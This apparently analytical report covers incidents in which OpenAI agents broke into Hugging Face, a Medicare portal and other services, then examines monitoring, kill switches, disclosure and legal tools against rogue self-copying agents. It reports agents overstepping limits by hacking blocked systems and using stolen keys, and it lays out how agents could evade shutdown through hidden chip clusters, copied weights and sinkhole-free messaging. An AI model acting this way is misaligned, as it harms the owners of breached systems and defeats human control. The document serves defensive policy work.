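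The agents could also have been stopped before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to the same kind of evaluation, where agents were already probing internal systems and passing messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal file service, so it took the service offline and made some fixes. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signs.

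Most of this account of the response comes from OpenAI. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). So their work didn't cover how OpenAI responded to the alert on 19 July or how completely it shut the models down. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired, helped check the key findings. Reuters' sources also support the most embarrassing part, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted, as reported in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

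Two outside cloud services were involved, but neither is known to have stopped the agents. OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove the publicly accessible files stored with Organization 1. The agents had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it to reach Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its platform had not been compromised. Organization 1 and Modal could each have closed the account or application involved, as a hosting provider does after an abuse report.

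That would have interrupted the attack but might not have ended it. Hugging Face described the agents' control points as "self-migrating", meaning that they moved between public services by themselves. OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, so Hugging Face could lock the agents out but couldn't shut down the model running them.

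### Medicare: 84 days before anyone told the government

In the Medicare case, nobody in the Australian government noticed the agent, so nobody locked it out. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. When the statistics portal blocked some of its requests, the agent broke in and opened public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

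OpenAI found the breach in a review of its models' past behaviour that it started after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Documents later tabled in parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, so it took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* dates the discovery to 11 August. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach itself to 18 July, which is probably a mistake, since the documents and most other reports date it to June.

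The email then sat unread. OpenAI had sent it to a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from the tabled documents (all times are Australian Eastern Standard Time):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI's email arrives |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find it in a daily check of the inbox |
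| 14 September | They begin to test whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, rate the impact "low", inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the national digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline at 6 pm |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach |

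The agent had finished long before anyone investigated, but closing the portal still protected it from later attackers. The flaw stayed open for 89 days after the agent used it, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 34 of them. Although the files weren't sensitive, the delay was serious because a criminal could have found the same flaw at any time.

The wording of the email may also have slowed the response. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and said that one of its models had used it. Services Australia handled the email mainly as a tip about a flaw, which its staff first had to confirm. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. If OpenAI had also called the Signals Directorate on 10 September, the government could probably have closed the portal several days sooner.

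Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. He also asked why government systems had missed the breach. It is fair to question both sides, because a website's owner can check its logs for refused requests followed by unusual commands without OpenAI's help.

### Incidents that outsiders reported first

In the DSEwiki case, OpenAI knew what its agents had done and decided not to tell the public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after the researchers published their findings.

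OpenAI said the posts weren't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A wiki's owner might reasonably count 17,000 unwanted posts as an incident. Most website owners would call them spam and report them, but they would need to know whom to contact. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

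On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, several of which involved other companies' services (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October 2025 a model uploaded a file to a temporary file-sharing site so it could cite it as a source. In April 2026 a group of agents told to use only local files put some of them on the public internet to share them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another model that searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. These actions did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they are harder for outsiders to spot because the uploads look like ordinary ones.

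Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Emergency brakes

Since July, OpenAI has changed what its staff must do when an alert arrives. Software reads the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and looks for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. The software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

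In June the staff on call let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. The rule would also have helped on 19 July, when staff took more than five hours after the alert to stop the evaluation. Even if both steps had taken their full 30 minutes, staff would have stopped it within an hour.

Because people can still miss an alert or hesitate, OpenAI is developing a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody responds quickly, and a tool that stops every evaluation of a given type across the company. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These automatic functions were still plans in the August report.

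OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this judgement after studying the attack, and the next one may look different. The monitoring also depends on models writing down what they intend to do. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests of Astra, a newer model, the chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If that trend continues, the monitoring will become less reliable as models become more capable.

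Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much monitoring can miss. The company tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitor never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. It must have caught the remaining 12 between one and nine times each. If it faced every attack ten times, its success rate per attempt was therefore between these two values:

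lowest: (8 × 10 + 12 × 1) / 400 = 23%

highest: (8 × 10 + 12 × 9) / 400 = 47%

Anthropic's statement that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour therefore applies only to attacks caught at least once in ten tries. These attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so the monitor may do better on ordinary misbehaviour. Still, an automatic shutdown can't respond to behaviour the monitor hasn't detected. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed.

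Companies that use agents can buy tools to stop them. MuleSoft, which belongs to the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems. This is sensible because an agent can do much less without credentials. But the agents at Hugging Face used credentials they had found on the public internet, and a company can't revoke credentials that belong to somebody else.

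### Who has to tell the victim?

OpenAI announced a reporting framework in September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be made public, and technical staff decide whether to publish it. According to news reports that Australian officials discussed, OpenAI would publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

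These deadlines are for telling the public, and a victim usually needs to know sooner. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. OpenAI also decides when a case is "ready". Publishing quickly can conflict with the victim's interests. During the Medicare case, the agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, partly because his team was still checking what the agent had done.

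OpenAI's technical report briefly mentions telling "affected parties" as one of several decisions that need a clear owner, but gives no deadline. OpenAI's separate *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, and doesn't commit to strict timelines for publication. Such a policy suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not exploited it. When a developer's own agent has already broken in, the victim needs the time of the attack, the addresses it came from and a list of what the agent accessed or changed, much as Shadowserver gives network owners the details of an infection.

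Governments set stricter deadlines for some incidents. Under the European Union's code for AI developers, a provider that learns of a serious incident must report it within five days if it is a cybersecurity breach, and within 15 days if it harms health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article also notes that thousands of agent posts on a dormant wiki don't clearly fit any of the reporting categories.

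In the United States, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that existing transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. He wants lawmakers to expand those laws because voluntary disclosure "has its limits". OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. In Australia, an inquiry is examining whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over the Medicare breach, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

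## Which of these tools would reach a rogue AI agent?

OpenAI was eventually able to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on OpenAI's own machines. No developer could switch off an agent that had its own copy of a model, ran it on servers it had rented or broken into, and could start further copies elsewhere. Defenders would have to treat that agent like a botnet, by working out what it depends on and getting the suppliers to cut it off.

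*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, calls this "rogue replication". It points to an "absence of convening authority", meaning no single party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. Nobody has that authority over botnets either, but private defenders have disabled many of them.

### What an agent needs, and who could cut it off

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe three ways in which agents could secretly add to their numbers. They could steal the keys to a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines. They could hack into computers and install a model that anyone can download. Or they could copy their own weights to an outside server. In each case the agent depends on different companies:

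| What the agent needs | Who could cut it off | Legal right | Nearest cybercrime counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Cloud or hosting provider | Customer contract | Abuse report to a hosting provider | The agent may look like any other paying customer |
| Stolen computing power | The machine's owner or internet provider | Ownership; customer contract | Shadowserver's reports on infected computers | Many owners ignore warnings |
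| Its own copy of the weights | Nobody, once the agent has hidden the file | Copyright or trade-secret law may cover stolen weights | Removal of malware files | Hidden copies keep working |
| Access to a hosted model | Model provider | Customer contract | Revoking stolen Azure OpenAI keys | The agent can steal another key or change provider |
| Money | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Customer contract; money-laundering law; court order | Coinbase's tracing of money stolen through Tycoon 2FA | An exchange can't freeze a wallet that the agent holds itself |
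| Email, phone and developer accounts | The company behind each account | Terms of service | Microsoft's closure of accounts linked to YAM Store | The agent can open new accounts |
| Communication through a domain name | Registrar or registry | Customer contract; ICANN contract; court order | Suspension or sinkhole | Some registries and registrars won't act |
| Communication without a domain name | The service that carries the messages, if there is one | Terms of service | CrowdStrike's action against Sality | There may be no name to sinkhole |

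Access to a hosted model is the easiest of these to cut off. The agent has to send the provider a request for every step, so it can't continue once the provider closes its account. Anthropic did this in September 2025, when it detected a suspected Chinese state espionage campaign that relied on its Claude models. Over about ten days it banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. But a capable agent would have good reason to avoid depending on one provider for long.

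If the agent runs its own copy of a model, nobody can revoke its access. Malware can run on a household router, but a large model needs much more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips holds 640, so each working copy needs two such servers. Defenders could therefore concentrate on the companies that rent out AI chips. This would work less well if a smaller model were good enough, because some smaller models run on a single gaming card.

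An agent can also keep its model in one place and send its traffic through hacked routers elsewhere. A blocklist would then contain the routers' addresses, and the agent could replace the routers much more cheaply than its servers. TrickBot's operators also used household devices.

If a rogue agent rents servers, a card company or bank can block its next payment, and the hosting provider will probably switch off the machines when the bill is overdue. Freezing the agent's money achieves little if it steals computing power instead.

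Sinkholes may not work at all. Each copy of an AI agent can carry the model and the goal, so it may never need to look for orders at a domain name. If the copies do exchange messages, they can leave files on public services, as OpenAI's agents did. The operator of such a service can delete the files and close the account, but has to know which ones they are. The copies might also contact one another directly, like Sality's infected machines. CrowdStrike drew those machines into its sinkholes, but by then the botnet was 23 years old.

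Without a sinkhole, defenders also have no list of victims. If a copy of the agent runs on a hacked server and contacts nothing that defenders control, the server's owner may have to discover it alone, from a higher electricity bill or a slow machine.

Even if the agent uses a domain, the registrar may have no duty to suspend that domain. An agent that earns money from an honest web shop does nothing that ICANN's contract defines as abuse.

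### Could anyone take the agent to court?

To get a court order like the one against Fox Tempest, a company needs an injury of its own, a defendant, and a law that the defendant has probably broken. The injury is easy to show if the agent has broken into the company's machines. In the United States, the company could then sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Microsoft might find it harder than usual to join in, because its trademark claim in the Necurs case depended on damage to Windows, and most AI servers run Linux.

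It is less clear who the defendant would be. Microsoft could sue unnamed "John Does" because there were people behind the botnets, but US law doesn't treat an AI system as a person. The plaintiff would probably sue whoever released the agent, rented its servers or profits from its work. If the agent opened the accounts itself and nobody profits, there may be no such person. If the agent had set up a shell company, the plaintiff could sue that company. The plaintiff could also sue the developer, who is usually easy to find, but an order against the developer can't stop a copy that the developer no longer controls.

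The US government can get around this problem through civil forfeiture, in which it sues the property itself, such as a cryptocurrency wallet connected with a crime. The case can go ahead even if no owner appears. Private companies rarely have that option. A trademark owner can sometimes sue a domain name directly when it can't find the registrant, but only if the name infringes its trademark.

The hardest case for a court is an agent that rents its servers honestly, pays on time and runs a model that anyone may download. Most of the usual claims then fail:

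| Claim | Agent on hacked machines | Agent that pays and infringes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse or trespass | Strong, for the owners of the machines | None |
| Trademark | Only if it imitates a brand or damages branded software | None |
| Copyright | Only if it copies protected software or material | None |
| Trade secrets | Possible if somebody stole the weights from a developer | None, because the weights are public |
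| Breach of contract | Usually none, because the owner has no contract with it | Only for the provider, and only if the terms forbid such a customer |

The All Writs Act doesn't fill this gap, because courts can use it only to support a case that is already properly before them. A company that just fears what an agent might do next has no present injury, so it has no court order to deliver to the hosting provider.

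Copyright notices have a similar limit, because they require an infringing copy. A developer whose weights had leaked could try sending notices, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated training process produces them. If the developer released the model under a permissive licence, copying it is not an infringement.

A hosting provider, though, can usually suspend a customer under its own terms without going to a judge. It could also add a rule that a named person or company must take responsibility for every automated customer. If an agent is breaking no laws, asking the provider to suspend it is therefore more promising than a lawsuit. But the decision would rest with the provider, which would lose a paying customer and might worry about cutting off a legitimate business, as Microsoft did to legitimate No-IP customers in 2014.

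Legislation could provide a better basis. For example, it might let a public authority ask a court to suspend the computing power running an agent that nobody takes responsibility for. The owner of a legitimate business would need a quick way to object. Defendants in the botnet cases formally had one but hardly ever used it.

### How fast would defenders have to be?

If the agent can copy itself, defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. If each copy makes *r* new copies a day and lasts *W* days on average, it makes *r* × *W* copies over its lifetime. The population shrinks only if that number is below one, so defenders must keep *W* below 1/*r*.

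At one new copy a day, the limit is one day. The table treats copying and removal as steady rates, so that the population changes by *r* − 1/*W* per copy per day. It starts with 100 copies:

| Average lifetime | Successors per copy | What happens | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.125 | Halves every 2.4 hours | None |
| 1 day | 1 | Stays level | About 100 |
| 2 days and 3 hours | 2.1 | Doubles every 31 hours | About 4,100 |
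| 11.5 days | 11.5 | Doubles every 18 hours | About 60,000 |

The three-hour and 11.5-day figures are removal times for TrickBot's servers and phishing domains, respectively. In the third row, defenders take two days to find each copy and remove it within three hours of finding it. The population still grows about fortyfold in a week, so a fast abuse desk helps little if detection is slow.

The rate of one copy a day is an assumption. At ten a day, the limit falls to 2.4 hours, so even removal within three hours is too slow. At one every ten days, the limit rises to ten days, and a population whose members last 11.5 days doubles only about every 53 days. Crawley and Tanaka cite a May 2026 paper reporting that language models can hack and copy themselves, but an experimental result doesn't give the rate on the open internet, where defenders interfere and AI chips cost money.

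Computer worms can spread very quickly because they are small and exploit one common flaw. After the Code-Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of machines in a very short time in 2001, Moore, Shannon and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, wrote *Internet Quarantine*, a study of how to contain worms. An agent that needs two expensive servers per copy would probably spread much more slowly, though it might spread faster if many accounts shared one running model.

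For the same reason, defenders should count only copies that can make more copies. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, moving weights to a new machine doesn't increase the population until a working system there can help add more. Weights stored on a drive don't count as a copy yet, although they could later.

#### One provider that never acts

The threshold assumes that defenders can remove every copy. If one copy in 20 instead lands at a bulletproof host that never removes anything, some copies will survive even if all other providers still act within three hours. If each copy makes one new copy a day, the population eventually doubles about every 12 days instead of disappearing, because the copies at the bulletproof host keep producing others. If only one copy in 100 lands there, the population doubles about every two months. Faster removal elsewhere can slow this growth but can't end it, however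 small the share that reaches the bulletproof host.

A real host would run out of machines. If it had room for 1,000 copies and was full, those copies would still start 1,000 others a day at other providers. If defenders removed each copy at those providers after three hours, about 143 would be running there at any moment. The agent would be contained in that its numbers would stop growing, but defenders would have to keep removing copies indefinitely.

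In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) proves a more general version of this result. In his example, a company allows its coding agents to copy themselves, and a few copies start others outside the authorised environment. Monitoring removes the escaped copies so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Their expected number can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and producing more of them. Cadotte therefore proposes limiting new escapes as well as the survival of old ones. For defenders outside the company, that means acting against the bulletproof host itself, by persuading other networks to refuse its traffic or asking the police to seize its servers.

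#### When refusing most requests isn't enough

Providers could also try to stop new copies at the sign-up stage. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) models agents that must ask for approval before starting others. If each agent makes *b* requests, the approval rate has to stay below 1/*b* to keep the population from growing. Even if a provider turns down 80% of requests, an agent that makes ten gets two through, and the population can double with every generation. With three successful copies per agent, the population reaches 100,000 in a median of 11 generations.

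A fixed limit on the total number of agents works even when the approval rate is too high. Cloud providers could impose one by letting new customers rent only a few AI chips until somebody has checked who they are. But an agent could open accounts under many names, and one provider's limit doesn't apply at other providers.

#### Agents that help one another

The analysis so far assumes that each copy makes new ones at the same rate regardless of how many others exist. Crawley and Tanaka instead model agents that work together to break into more computers. A joint attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a share μ of the agents disappears in every round. The population grows when *p* is above μ/κ. The probability *p* rises with the size of the group because a larger group can search for weaknesses more thoroughly. A small group may therefore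 die out while a larger group of identical agents grows.

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to maintain their numbers, so they decline. Above about 463 agents, the same population grows. A laboratory that tested only 16 would wrongly conclude that the agents were harmless in this respect. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16.

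The model also shows how valuable early removal could be. If defenders doubled the share of agents lost in each round, the required success rate would rise from 20% to 40%, and the critical size would rise from 463 to about 1.7 million by Crawley and Tanaka's formula. The size of that jump depends on their assumption that extra agents add only a little to the group's success, so it isn't a reliable forecast. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a "toy theory" and don't claim that any existing population is near the threshold. They also assume that an agent's chance of being caught doesn't depend on the size of the group, although a large group probably attracts more attention.

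### Could hidden clusters survive?

In November 2024 METR, which later analysed the Hugging Face attack, published a threat model in which rogue agents spread across hidden clusters of AI chips. METR argued that it would be impractical for authorities to shut down these clusters, although its authors disagreed about parts of the threat model.

The argument is most convincing about the supply of chips. Chips are scattered around the world in data centres, offices and gaming computers, and some companies rent them out after checking little more than the payment. An agent with money could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, have deliveries sent to intermediaries or set up a fake start-up. It could then divide its copies among a hundred small clusters with different suppliers and security, so defenders who found one would learn little about the other 99.

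An agent that rents its computing power depends on companies that can cut it off at any time. A cloud provider doesn't have to prove a crime before closing an account, and if the provider refuses to close it, card companies can threaten to stop processing the provider's payments. An agent that commits fraud to pay for computing power also leaves victims, who complain to banks and the police. The more copies it runs, the more money it needs and the more traces it leaves. Rogue agents would also have far fewer chips than the big AI companies, which could use their own models to look for the agents.

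These replies work better against large groups than small ones. A provider notices an unpaid bill quickly but has less reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, breaks no rules and uses only two servers. Defenders could probably keep a rogue population away from most of the world's AI chips, as METR's critics argue, but they might still struggle to find the last few clusters, as METR argues. Criminal botnets have survived in this way for years, and a rogue population could grow back from a surviving cluster once defenders relaxed.

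*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containing an AI system from eliminating it. In this framework, defenders first contain the system by cutting off its computing power, networks or electricity. They must then eliminate the threat before lifting the restrictions, because the system may have left dormant copies on other devices. The Conficker case supports this advice, because defenders let part of their own defenses expire while computers were still infected.

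Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a deliberately hostile system into three classes. Class 0 includes closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. Class 1 includes shutting down parts of the network and denying the system computing power, with several countries working together. Class 2 extends to switching off power supplies and factories, even at the risk of catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse. For accidents, such as agents that interact too quickly for people to intervene, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges. He cites RAND's November 2025 study of extreme measures, which considered shutting down the internet and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

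Abuse reports, account closures and domain seizures all belong in Class 0. Private defenders have no authority to shut down national networks, nor should they. But if providers remove the first copies within hours, a government is less likely to need the drastic measures in the higher classes. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, yet in the replication model the time needed to find a copy can matter more than the time needed to remove it. Verification matters too, because a mistaken Class 1 shutdown would harm far more people than the No-IP seizure did.

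### What could fill the gaps?

Providers could prepare for such an agent in several ways without waiting for new laws. Experience with botnets and phishing gives some idea of which would work.

#### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier would be a label, ideally one outsiders can't forge, that links an agent's activity to a company responsible for it. DSEwiki's owner could have used one to learn whom to contact, and Hugging Face might have recognised OpenAI's agents on the first day. The watermarks in Cobalt Strike already serve a similar purpose.

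A rogue agent would leave out its identifier or steal someone else's, much as Fox Tempest got past Microsoft's identity checks. Identifiers are therefore most useful against accidents caused by agents whose developers want to be found. They could help indirectly with hostile agents if cloud companies required one from every automated customer. Nosyk and colleagues found less abuse at registrars with stricter rules for buyers, which gives some reason for hope, although an agent refused by one company could try another.

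#### Shared abuse contacts

Cloud and model providers could agree on a list of contacts who are available day and night to take reports about agents. This is probably the cheapest improvement, and it would avoid the dead mailboxes that abuse.ch encountered in 2018. Nobody found OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach for more than 35 hours. In that time, a population of agents that made one copy a day per member, and lost none, would have more than quadrupled.

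A contact is only useful if the person who answers has authority to act. Cloud providers could easily promise to confirm every report, as registrars must, but no equivalent of ICANN exists to punish those that ignore good evidence. A voluntary contact list would also attract the more responsible companies first. If the sale of computing power is as spread out as the sale of attack domains, a list of ten large providers would still leave an agent many other providers to use.

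#### A common feed of indicators

A shared feed would let one provider warn the others about an agent's account names, payment details, stolen keys and server addresses. Malware researchers already share such traces through ThreatFox, so the technical part isn't new.

Persuading companies to contribute is harder, as Moore and Clayton found with the takedown companies. Cloud providers might also hesitate to share data about a customer who may turn out to be innocent, especially across borders. Finder's fees or free access for regular contributors could help. A neutral organisation would have to run the feed, and it would need funding. Shadowserver lost its main sponsor in 2020, which is a good argument for sharing the cost among many members from the start.

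Indicators may also go out of date sooner than they do for malware, because an agent can write new code, open new accounts and change how it behaves. The feed should therefore include things that are hard for the agent to replace, such as its source of AI chips or money. It should also record which accounts researchers are watching. Otherwise one company could close an account that another was using to find more copies of the agent, much as Microsoft seized domains that abuse.ch had already sinkholed.

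#### Prepared court papers

Lawyers could draft complaints in advance for cases that existing law covers, such as stolen computing power or stolen model keys. This would save less time than it seems, because drafting is rarely the slow part. Investigators would still need to find the servers and gather sworn evidence.

The court papers would be more useful if they requested a court monitor, because a self-copying agent could make a list of servers obsolete before the judge rules. They should also ask the provider to act under a secrecy order before anyone takes over its systems, which would probably have prevented the No-IP outage. Better drafting would not help against an agent that breaks no law, and a US order would still need a foreign provider's cooperation.

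#### Joint drills

RAND has already run exercises of this kind for government decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president. Such an exercise can show whether officials understand their options, but not whether a hosting provider's abuse desk answers at night.

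Providers could test that with a harmless program that opens accounts at several clouds and starts a limited number of copies. The organisers would report it to one provider and measure how long the others took to find and stop the remaining copies. The measured times would replace the borrowed removal times in the replication model. The test would also expose practical faults, like the overloaded servers in the No-IP case, while they were still easy to fix.

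Drills have a better chance than the feed because companies can take part without giving competitors their customer data. Their likely weakness is that bulletproof hosts won't volunteer, so the results would show how quickly willing providers can act but wouldn't cover the hosts that never act.
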